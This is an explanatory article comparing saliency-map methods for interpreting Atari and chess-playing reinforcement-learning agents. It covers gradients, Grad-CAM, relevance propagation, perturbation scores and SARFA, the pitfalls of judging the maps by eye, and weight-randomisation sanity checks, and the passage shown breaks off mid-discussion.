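# Choosing between saliency methods for trained agents: judgement by eye and objective tests

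## What is a saliency map of a trained agent, and how do the methods differ?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output, usually as a heat map laid over the image. On a video game frame, it might highlight the ball, an enemy, or the points counter. Researchers first developed these maps for image classifiers, neural networks that sort photographs into categories. They then applied them to trained agents, neural networks that have learned through reinforcement learning to choose actions that earn reward. Most work on agents uses Atari 2600 games, in which the agent works from the same screen a human player sees.

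Two saliency methods applied to the same agent at the same moment can highlight different things. Some of this disagreement comes from approximation, but much of it comes from formulas that measure different quantities under the same name. Going through the formulas therefore helps before asking which method is best.

### From pixels to actions

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. At each step, the network receives the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and produces a number called a Q-value for each available action. The Q-value is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. A fully trained agent takes the action with the highest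 Q-value. This rule for choosing actions based on observations is the agent's policy.

The state value is the total future reward the agent expects from its present situation. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the alternatives. Huber and colleagues compute it as the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all n actions, where I is the image and a the action:

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (1/n) Σ q(I, a′)

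Every Q-value has two parts. The average reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage reflects how the action compares with the others. The average can vary widely between positions. In Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues saw Q-values around 1 in some positions and around 50 in others, but the choice of action depends only on the differences between Q-values within a single position.

Some agents output action probabilities and a value estimate separately, so each output can have its own saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) drew both maps for agents trained with A3C, an algorithm that trains a network to output a probability for each action (the "actor") and an estimate of the state's value (the "critic"). The regions that mattered for the actor, shown in blue, were generally very different from those that mattered for the critic,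 shown in red.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 32 works that use saliency maps to explain an agent's choice of action. Fifteen rely on attention mechanisms, ten perturb the image and seven use gradients. Attention mechanisms are modules that make the network give more weight to some parts of the image. Designers normally build them in before training, so they are little help to someone who wants to explain an agent that is already trained.

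### Gradient methods

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the Q-value of the chosen action changes as that pixel is brightened slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single pass backwards from output to input.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained why the size of the gradient might stand for importance. In a linear model with score S(I) = wᵀI + b, the size of each weight in w shows how strongly the matching pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, with weights w = ∂S/∂I taken at I₀. Their map shows the absolute value of each weight, or the largest one where a pixel has several colour channels. For an agent, a Q-value takes the place of the class score S. (In a DQN the channels are successive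 frames, so taking the largest value would fold four moments of play into one picture.)

A large gradient marks a pixel where a small change would move the output a lot. But a pixel can matter a lot to the output and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only x could have produced the output. An agent's Q-value could flatten in the same way, for example when an enemy is already so close that moving one pixel closer makes no difference.

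Their remedy is a method called integrated gradients. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral reference image x′, often plain black, to the actual image x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and i is the index of a pixel. In the one-input example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the amount by which the output rose. The scores of all pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

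The reference image can cause problems when the model is an agent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores describe the input alone. An empty screen may not be neutral for an agent. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely perturbed frame a higher Q-value than the real one.

Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the gradient to get a cleaner picture. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, which removes the influences that would have lowered the output. The images are crisp but, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, they no longer show the true gradient. Selvaraju, Cogswell and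 colleagues (2016) observed another problem in image classifiers in *Grad-CAM*. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". If an agent's maps for going left and going right were that similar, they would do little to explain its choice.

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues proposed instead, gives up detail to get maps that differ between outputs. Networks that process images usually contain convolutional layers, in which each filter produces a feature map, a small grid showing where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and proceeds in two steps. It first averages the gradient of the output y over all Z positions of each feature map Aᵏ, which gives that feature map a weight:

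αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds the feature maps together in proportion to their weights and keeps only the positive part:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The final ReLU discards evidence against the action, so a Grad-CAM map shows only evidence for it. The map is also coarse. The classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used produced a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which Grad-CAM stretches over the image. Agents often have smaller networks. The network that Greydanus and colleagues trained halves an 80 × 80 image four times, so Grad-CAM on its last convolutional layer would produce a grid of 5 × 5 cells, each 16 pixels wide. In Pong, one cell could contain both the ball and the paddle.

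### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its "relevance", among the units that fed into it, in the simplest version in proportion to how much each contributed. A conservation rule keeps the total constant from layer to layer, so if the agent's Q-value is 2, the relevance of all the pixels in principle also sums to 2.

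*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP as its main method for agents because LRP maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. The paper repeats its key results with other methods because methods can produce different maps and there is no correct map to compare them against.

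Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network is wired. Two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input can receive different LRP maps, which cannot happen with gradients or integrated gradients. This is a defect for someone who wants to know which inputs the agent's behaviour depends on, but someone who wants to trace how this particular network reached its output might accept it, since two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

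### Perturbation methods

The remaining methods don't need access to the network's internals. They change part of the image, run the agent again and compare the outputs. Each method combines a way of changing the image with a way of scoring the change in output. These are separate choices, though people often discuss them as if they were one.

Occlusion is the oldest and simplest version. It slides a black or grey square across the image and scores the pixels under the square by how much the chosen action's Q-value falls, q(I) − q(I′), where I is the original image and I′ is the altered one. Iyer and colleagues used the same subtraction in 2018, but hid whole objects instead of square regions. A flat patch also adds colours and edges of its own, as Greydanus and colleagues note, and the network may react to those.

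Their alternative was to blur. For each location they mix the original frame with a blurred copy, using a soft circular mask, so that the picture is smeared at that point and unchanged further away. If the ball in Pong is there, its pixels spread out and the agent becomes less certain of where it is. The score for the policy is

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

in which π(I) stands for the list of the actor's raw outputs, one per action, before the network converts them into probabilities. The formula takes the change in each output, squares it, adds the squares and halves the sum. The map for the critic uses the same formula with the state value in place of the list. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80 × 80 frame makes 256 runs of the network per map, and filled in the rest by interpolation.

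A DQN has no separate actor, so Huber and colleagues put all of its Q-values into the formula. As a result, the policy map also reflects the state value. Greydanus and colleagues used agents with a memory and blurred only the current frame, so the blur did not change what the agents remembered from earlier frames.

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by thousands of random masks that each dim some regions and leave others visible. The score of a pixel λ is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible that pixel was:

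S(λ) = (1/(p·N)) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

N is the number of masks, p is the probability that a cell of a mask stays visible, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the Q-value tends to be high when the area around the ghost is visible, that area gets a high score. The masks start as small random grids, which are then enlarged smoothly and shifted at random. Masking each pixel independently would need far more samples, and scattered changes to single pixels can change a network's output in ways that have little to do with the picture's content.

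LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It deletes random combinations of them, records the agent's output for each version, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts this output from which superpixels are present. Versions closer to the original image count for more in the fit. Each superpixel's score is its weight in the simple model, so every pixel in a patch gets the same value. The shapes on the map therefore come from the segmentation algorithm, not from the agent.

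SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) specifies how to score the effect of changing the image but leaves open how to change it. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Explain Your Move* after looking at saliency maps for Stockfish, a chess program. In one position, Stockfish, playing White, traps the opponent's rook and queen with a bishop move. Earlier formulas marked White's own queen as salient, although it plays no part in the trap, because White's prospects would be much worse without a queen, whatever the move. They also marked a black pawn whose removal would have made a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the move actually played.

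SARFA has one ingredient for each problem. To deal with the queen, it turns the Q-values into shares that sum to one,

P(I, a) = exp(q(I, a)) / Σ exp(q(I, a′))

and takes the fall in the chosen action's share, Δp = P(I, a) − P(I′, a). If hiding something lowers all Q-values equally, the shares do not move and Δp is zero. To deal with the pawn, it leaves out the chosen action, computes shares among the other actions only, and measures how much these differ before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they part. From it comes K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and sinks towards 0 when they do not. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

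S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Puri and colleagues use a harmonic mean because it is low if either number is low. A feature should therefore score high only if it affects the chosen action and leaves the ranking of the other actions largely unchanged.

### One position, several answers

To compare the scoring formulas, imagine a Pac-Man agent with three actions, left, right and down, and Q-values of (2, 1, 0), so it goes left. Hiding the score display changes the Q-values to (1, 0, −1). The expected return falls by 1 for every action, so left keeps the same lead. Hiding an edible ghost in the left corridor instead changes the original Q-values to (1, 1, 0), and left now ties with right.

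The blur method's formula gives the display ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 and the ghost ½(1²) = 0.5, so the display looks three times as important. The plain drop in the chosen action's Q-value is 1 in both cases. For SARFA, the share of left is initially 0.67. Hiding the display doesn't change it, so Δp is 0 and the score is 0. Hiding the ghost lowers the share to 0.42, so Δp is about 0.24. The balance between the other two actions doesn't change, so K is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.24 / 1.24, or about 0.39.

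For the same agent, position and hidden objects, the blur formula ranks the display above the ghost, the plain drop ties them, and SARFA ranks the ghost above the display. All three formulas are correct, but they measure different things. The blur formula measures any change in any output, the plain drop measures how much the agent's expectations for going left depend on the object, and SARFA measures whether the object favours left over the alternatives. The drop in advantage, which follows directly from the definition above, gives the same order as SARFA, with 0 for the display and 0.67 for the ghost.

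Suppose a third object, a dangerous ghost, is in the lower corridor. Hiding it changes the Q-values to (2, 1, 2), because moving down is then safe and as good as moving left.

| Hidden object | Q-values afterwards | Blur formula | Drop in chosen Q-value | Drop in its advantage | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edible ghost, left | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
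| Dangerous ghost, below | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The blur formula ranks the dangerous ghost first, and the plain drop ranks it last. SARFA scores it almost as high as the edible ghost, although by SARFA's own reasoning it resembles the black pawn, which affects only an action the agent did not take. K falls to 0.68, but SARFA's score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, in this case Δp. Whether the dangerous ghost should count is debatable, since it is a good reason for not going down.

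Both scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If every Q-value in the example were ten times as large, the agent would play exactly as before, but the edible ghost's blur score would rise from 0.5 to 50 and its SARFA score from 0.39 to 0.67.

Huber and colleagues report that the other perturbation methods they tried often highlighted the score in Pac-Man, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to decide which way to turn.

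Methods can still differ in this way when they satisfy stricter rules. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with a method from economics, the Shapley–Shubik value, on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs 1 and 3, and zero as the reference for both, integrated gradients attributes the whole result to the first input, while Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each. They concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

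### What it would mean for a map to be right

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is the degree to which a map shows what the agent's computation actually used. Plausibility is the degree to which a map agrees with what a person expects or finds convincing. A map can have either one without the other. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A faithful map of this classifier looks wrong because it highlights the grass, while a map that highlights the cow looks right but hides the flaw that a person inspecting the model would want to find. For the Pac-Man agent, a map that doesn't highlight the score display is more plausible. Whether it is also more faithful depends on whether the map is supposed to explain the choice of direction or the Q-value.

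Checking faithfulness is hard for any deep network because we have no independent account of what it computes. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, write that an explanation can therefore be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell", and they consider the problem worse for agents than for classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that an odd-looking map may result from a fault in the method or from odd behaviour in the model, and that the map alone is not enough to tell which.

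To test saliency maps for an image classifier, researchers can draw a box around the labelled object in each image, such as a cow, and count how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the box. As Petsiuk and colleagues stress, this measures plausibility, but it gives a common standard for comparing methods. A frame of Ms. Pac-Man has no such label. Several actions may be equally good, and no dataset lists the pixels that should have decided between them.

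An agent may also choose a move for a reward that arrives many steps later and has no visible trace in the current frame, or because of information from an earlier frame. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, their agent's saliency map centred on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They took this as a sign that the agent exploits the game's predictability. But they blurred only the current frame, and an agent that remembers the ball's path may barely react to that. The agent could still have relied heavily on the ball a few frames earlier, even though the ball scored low in the map.

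Finally, unlike a classifier's output for "cow", which concerns only cows, a DQN's output for "left" (its Q-value) combines how well the game is likely to go overall with how good a move left is. A saliency map can accurately show what influenced the Q-value and still mislead someone who reads it as the reason the agent went left. Huber and colleagues therefore evaluate each map twice, once against the Q-value and once against the advantage, which reflects only the merits of the move.

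## How do researchers pick a method by looking, and what can go wrong?

Since nobody has a correct map to compare against, many researchers make maps with several methods, look at them and keep the method whose maps seem clearest. Some present this comparison openly. More often, they justify the choice with a single sentence about why they prefer a method, or with a figure that puts a new method's map next to an older method's.

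### Six methods compared by eye

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared six methods on agents trained for two Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish, collects divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out.

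They trained four kinds of agent. One was a variant of the DQN that computes the state value and the advantages in separate streams, then merges them into Q-values. Another added an attention mechanism and an LSTM, which carries information over from earlier frames. The other two were A3C agents, one with an LSTM and one without. The agents with an LSTM played only Seaquest, so the comparison covers six pairings of agent and game.

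Three of the methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. A fourth, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Rosynski and colleagues devised the last two, G1Grad-CAM and G2Grad-CAM. G1Grad-CAM applies guided backpropagation's rule of dropping negative signals to Grad-CAM, and G2Grad-CAM multiplies the G1Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

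Rosynski and colleagues gave every method the same game states, so none benefited from easier frames. They laid the original frame over each map at half opacity to see which objects the highlights fell on. They defined only one criterion, stability, and did not score the maps numerically. They called a method "stable" if its highlights were visible on most frames of a video, and "not stable" if they appeared only on every fourth or fifth frame or less often.

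| Method | Strengths they reported | Weaknesses they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Picks up some important objects | Very noisy, a poor tool for debugging |
| Guided backpropagation | Shows most objects on most frames, works from any layer or stream | Faint on the paddle in Breakout |
| Grad-CAM | Shows ball, paddle and the ball's earlier positions in Breakout | Sometimes inverted, misses the oxygen bar and the collected divers |
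| Guided Grad-CAM, G2Grad-CAM | Nothing that their ingredients don't already show | Very unstable, because an inverted Grad-CAM map wipes out the objects |
| G1Grad-CAM | Clearest of all for the DQN variant in Breakout | Shows nothing for the best-trained Seaquest agent |

They concluded that guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable results for every agent in both games. It showed almost everything the Grad-CAM methods showed, and more. They also valued its negative gradients, because the contrast between positive and negative areas around an object seemed to grow as an agent improved.

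Their other reason was practical. While they were building the agent with attention, their network scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest. Guided backpropagation maps of the two streams showed that only the advantage stream was learning sensibly, while the gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors, one in how they had linked a layer and one in how they merged the streams. The score alone would not have exposed the problem, because it looked respectable. In an early version of the A3C agent with memory, no gradient reached the input from the output. They checked the layers one by one and found that only the first three were learning. When they replaced the faulty part with ordinary LSTM layers, the agent began to learn.

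These cases are good evidence that a developer should look at gradients, but weaker evidence for guided backpropagation in particular, since Rosynski and colleagues do not report trying the other methods on the same faulty networks. Plain gradients can also start from any layer. In the A3C case, the fault was visible without a picture, because the gradients were zero when printed as numbers.

By the visual standard that Rosynski and colleagues used, guided backpropagation was not the best method for every agent. According to the captions to their detailed results, it showed nothing in either game at normal brightness for the actor of the plain A3C agent. In Breakout, they multiplied the gradients by 250 to make them visible. Grad-CAM was the only method that picked out both the ball and the paddle for that actor, though in inverted form, and in Seaquest it clearly highlighted the fish and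 the submarine. The faint gradients may be only a display problem, so these results don't show that Grad-CAM is more faithful.

Strong highlights also didn't reliably go with good play. The DQN variant played Breakout well, even though the saliency map barely highlighted its paddle. In Seaquest, the map strongly highlighted the submarine, but the same type of agent played badly.

Grad-CAM and G1Grad-CAM are meant to produce a different map for each action, so Rosynski and colleagues expected the maps to highlight a particular fish when the submarine swam towards it or away from it. But no object stood out as more important for the action taken. They suggest that averaging over all the feature maps may have hidden the difference. Their choice of layer may also have contributed, because they usually applied Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer, where the maps looked best but which is furthest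 from the decision. The comparison identified the method that displays the most objects on the screen, but it did not find one that explains why the agent moved as it did, which is what many people want a saliency map for.

Rosynski and colleagues also rejected an earlier criticism that guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on what the network has learned, but they did not repeat the experiment behind that criticism.

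### The same habit elsewhere

Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the "generally poor quality" of gradient maps motivated their blur method, and they printed a gradient map and a blur map side by side. They computed the saliency score from the actor's raw outputs instead of its probabilities because this made the maps sharper.

They also had a better argument for the blur, one that doesn't depend on how good its maps look. A gradient can point towards a change in the image that could never occur in the game, such as a faint speckle across the whole screen, whereas a local blur corresponds roughly to being unsure where something is. They checked the method on agents with a planted cue as well.

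Puri and colleagues presented SARFA with side-by-side pictures from chess, Go, Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. In chess they could support the pictures by analysing the position, as they did with White's queen. No such analysis is available for the Atari games, so readers have only the pictures for judging their claim that SARFA highlights regions more precisely and that the blur method highlights several regions irrelevant to the action. For Go they show one position, in which Black tries to rescue three threatened stones. The blur method marks nearly every stone on the board, while SARFA marks the four white stones making the threat and the black stones around them. Puri and colleagues call SARFA's result correct, meaning that it matches their own reading of the position, but it is not known whether the Go program relied on the same stones.

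The researchers also ran tests in which chess players solved puzzles and experts marked the important pieces. All of these tests used chess, so the only evidence that SARFA is better for the Atari agents is the pictures.

Researchers also judge saliency methods by eye in work on image models. In a 2021 paper, for example, Pan and colleagues described their own method's maps as "obviously better" than the alternatives.

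In a more careful recent study, Beylier and colleagues tracked what agents rely on as they learn. They also judged methods partly by eye, preferring LRP for its sharp maps, but they backed this up by measuring how much of each method's saliency fell on the objects rather than the background in a custom version of Pong. LRP put the largest share on the objects. The blur method, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the frame, each put more than 60% on the background.

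Researchers who add up saliency object by object have a sensible reason to avoid a method that spreads saliency past the objects' edges. But a large share of saliency on objects is a sign of faithfulness only if the agent relies on objects and ignores everything else. A program that simply outlined the ball and paddles would score perfectly by this measure.

Beylier and colleagues also checked their maps in ways that didn't rely on appearance. They used the same set of frames throughout training, so any change in the maps over time had to come from the network. They also repeated key results with the other methods and compared the maps with behaviour. In Breakout, agents whose maps put about 60% of the saliency on the bricks played far worse when the bricks changed colour, while agents with about 20% there were hardly affected.

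One disagreement in their results shows how hard it is to avoid judging methods by how their maps look. In custom Pong, the other three methods gave the agent's displayed score much more weight than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the blurrier methods may have let saliency from the paddle leak onto the score when the paddle was near the top of the screen. That may be right, but the agents may instead have used the score, and LRP may have given it too little weight. The sharpness of the maps doesn't show which explanation is correct.

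### From highlights to explanations

Choosing a method by eye would matter less if researchers then tested what they read from its maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed how often researchers do this. They searched papers that cited the original work on four kinds of saliency map, made using gradients, perturbations, masking of whole objects, or attention. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents, which appeared in 11 of the papers.

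All 46 claims treat the highlighted areas as what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims come with any further experiment, and none of these is among the 30 based on gradients or attention.

The three exceptions show that such a check can be simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the path. The agent didn't eat it and carried on as before. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from its usual place on the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues thought that their Seaquest agent had not learned that it needed to surface. They let it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

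The survey's 46 claims are not all independent. In the full list that Atrey and colleagues published, 17 claims come from one paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from one by Greydanus and colleagues, so two papers account for more than half. The survey also ends in 2019, so it documents a common practice in the early work on agents but doesn't show how common the practice is now.

Atrey and colleagues describe three pitfalls, the first of which is subjectivity. A saliency method doesn't define concepts such as "aiming" or measure whether one agent aims more than another, so the viewer has to decide what counts as aiming. Yang and colleagues, for example, watched an agent play the racing game Enduro, in which the player must overtake a set number of cars each day. With 13 cars to go, the highlights moved from the cars to the counter, and they wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance".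 Another viewer might say that the agent was checking its progress, or that the counter's digits had begun to affect its estimate of future reward.

Some readings are also unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could show them to be wrong. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask what experiment could count against this reading. If the agent doesn't shoot at the next diver, one can still defend the reading by saying the agent understood this time.

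The remaining pitfall is cognitive bias. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into types of objects and working out what causes what, and they expect the agent to have done the same. They take a bright patch on the ball as proof that the network has a concept of a ball, and bright patches on the ball and bricks as proof that it is aiming. The network may have learned something different, such as to react to a few pixels in one corner of the screen.

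One map can also fit several explanations of an agent's behaviour. The Pong map described earlier, with the paddle lit up and the ball dark, fits both an agent that exploits the game's predictability and one that remembers the ball's path. Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the values in the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much its policy changed. The change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, as one would expect if the agent were relying on its memory of the ball then. But they point out that the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so this result fits both explanations too.

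### Why a good-looking map can be wrong

On Atari screens, the objects that matter to a player are mostly small bright shapes on a plain background. Any procedure that responds to contrast will highlight them, whether or not the agent uses them. An edge detector, for example, would neatly outline every fish in Seaquest without using any information about the agent.

It would also be perfectly stable by the definition that Rosynski and colleagues used. A faithful map might be less stable. If an agent takes the oxygen bar into account only when the bar is nearly empty, the map should highlight the bar only then, and a viewer looking for stability would count that against the method. Stability also depends on the display. Rosynski and colleagues found that the highlights flickered more when they scaled the brightness separately for each frame than when they scaled it over the whole video.

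Saliency maps can also highlight objects before the agent has learned anything. Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in custom Pong and found that LRP gave it a substantially larger share of the saliency at the very start of training. The map may have been accurate, since a larger ball changes more of the input and can easily have more effect on an untrained network. But a viewer would probably have concluded from it that the agent had learned to watch the ball.

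This affects one of the recommendations in Rosynski and colleagues' comparison. After 325 episodes of Seaquest, when three quarters of the agent's moves so far had been random, G1Grad-CAM already highlighted fish, the submarine and the remaining lives. The rewards did not show any learning until about 1,500 episodes. The researchers therefore proposed using the method to tell up to five times sooner whether a network is learning. To support this, they needed to compare the map with one from the same network before training, but they did not report one.

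The opposite mistake is to reject a map because it looks odd, since some agents do rely on odd things. Greydanus and colleagues examined partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents whose maps highlighted the corridors Pac-Man had already cleared, but not the ghosts or Pac-Man itself. The agents seemed to be using the emptied corridors to work out where they were. A researcher who chose the method that highlighted the ghosts would have rejected the map that pointed to this problem.

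Viewers dislike plain gradient maps because they are speckled, but the speckle reflects the network's actual behavior. The gradient measures exactly how the network responds to tiny changes in each pixel of a given frame, and that response can vary wildly from pixel to pixel. One could reasonably argue that the response to tiny changes is the wrong thing to measure, but smoothing the map until it looks tidy doesn't make it a more accurate measure of that response.

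The choice of frames also makes judgement by eye less reliable. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted the strategies and features that stood out. A printed figure has room for only a few frames. If a new method looked better than an old one on just 5% of frames, a single episode of that length would still contain 100 favourable examples, more than enough for any paper. Researchers can select these frames without intending to mislead, because they notice the frames on which a method seems to make sense.

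### Two viewers, two verdicts

Viewers can judge the same pictures very differently. In one experiment, two researchers independently assessed 14 agents trained to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. There were two agents for each number of training levels, and the researchers were not told how many levels an agent had trained on. Their interface applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer of the network and coloured the places where each of eight features raised or lowered the agent's estimate of success. The researchers judged how consistently each feature focused on the same kind of object and whether its influence made sense.

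The table gives the percentage of features that each researcher judged interpretable.

| Training levels | First agent: researcher 1 | First agent: researcher 2 | Second agent: researcher 1 | Second agent: researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 300 | 22.5 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 |
| 1,000 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 |
| 3,000 | 45 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 |
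| 30,000 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 83.75 |
| 100,000 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 |

The researchers agreed that agents trained on at least 10,000 levels had far more interpretable features than most of those trained on 1,000 or fewer. But their ratings of individual agents differed by about 17 percentage points on average. For the first agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

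Researchers 1 and 2 also disagreed about which of two agents was better. Researcher 1 scored the first 100-level agent above the first 3,000-level agent, and researcher 2 did the opposite. The experiment compared agents within one interface, not saliency methods, so it doesn't directly estimate how often two people would choose different methods. But it suggests that one person's preference is weak evidence unless the difference is large.

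The scoring also favoured features that seemed plausible, because influence from background objects counted against a feature. An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, and one such agent appeared to use background objects to track how much of the level was left. If so, an interface that highlighted the background was showing what the agent did, and the raters were right to find it hard to interpret. A low score would then have reflected the agent's odd strategy rather than a fault in the map.

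### What looking is good for

Looking at saliency maps is still useful despite these problems. It takes little time or computation, since guided backpropagation needs only one backward pass per frame and a developer can watch the maps for a whole game in minutes. It also catches obvious faults, such as a blank map or frames stacked in the wrong order. Rosynski and colleagues found the frame-order error in one of their own agents.

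Looking at maps can also suggest what to check next. The odd Ms. Pac-Man maps led Greydanus and colleagues to inspect the game's rewards, and they found that the agent received zero reward, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Anyone can check this without trusting the maps. In CoinRun, the interface appeared to show a feature that detected buzzsaws, a hazard in the game. When the researchers edited the network to suppress that feature, the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed.

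Atrey and colleagues similarly recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses to test by experiment, and advise against using them alone as explanations.

For exploration, a method that highlights too much does less harm than one that highlights too little, because a researcher can test a false lead and drop it, but a map gives no reason to test something it leaves out. For example, someone who had seen only the Grad-CAM maps of the Seaquest agents would have had no reason to ask what those agents did about oxygen. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight nearly every object, but this is less of a problem in exploration than in explaining a particular move.

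## Does the map change when the agent's learned weights are destroyed?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a simple test to detect saliency methods that, like an edge detector, ignore what the network has learned. They replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and redraw the saliency map for the same image. Everything the network learned is stored in those weights, so a map that stays the same can't reflect that learning, however convincing it looks. Researchers often call this a sanity check, or the model parameter randomisation test.

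In a linear model, the gradient map consists of the weights, so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the model's weights.

### The procedure

In the main version of the test, the experimenter draws a map from the trained network, then randomises the layers one after another, from the output back towards the image, until no learned weights remain. After randomising each layer, the experimenter draws a new map and compares it with the original. In another version, only one layer is random at a time and the rest keep their learned weights, which shows which layers the map depends on.

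Adebayo and colleagues measure similarity in several ways. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the maps one small window at a time. The last measure correlates the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within small cells. It mainly picks up outlines.

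"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also proposes a test that shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A method that explains the link between images and labels should give this network different maps from those it gives a network trained on the correct labels. The test doesn't carry over directly to agents, because they learn from rewards and have no labels to shuffle.

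### Results on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues ran the main test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, randomising its weights in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, even when every weight was random. These maps also looked the most like the output of an edge detector, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still describes both methods as essentially edge detectors.

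Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation also stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula, which depends on the image and the reference image but not on the network.

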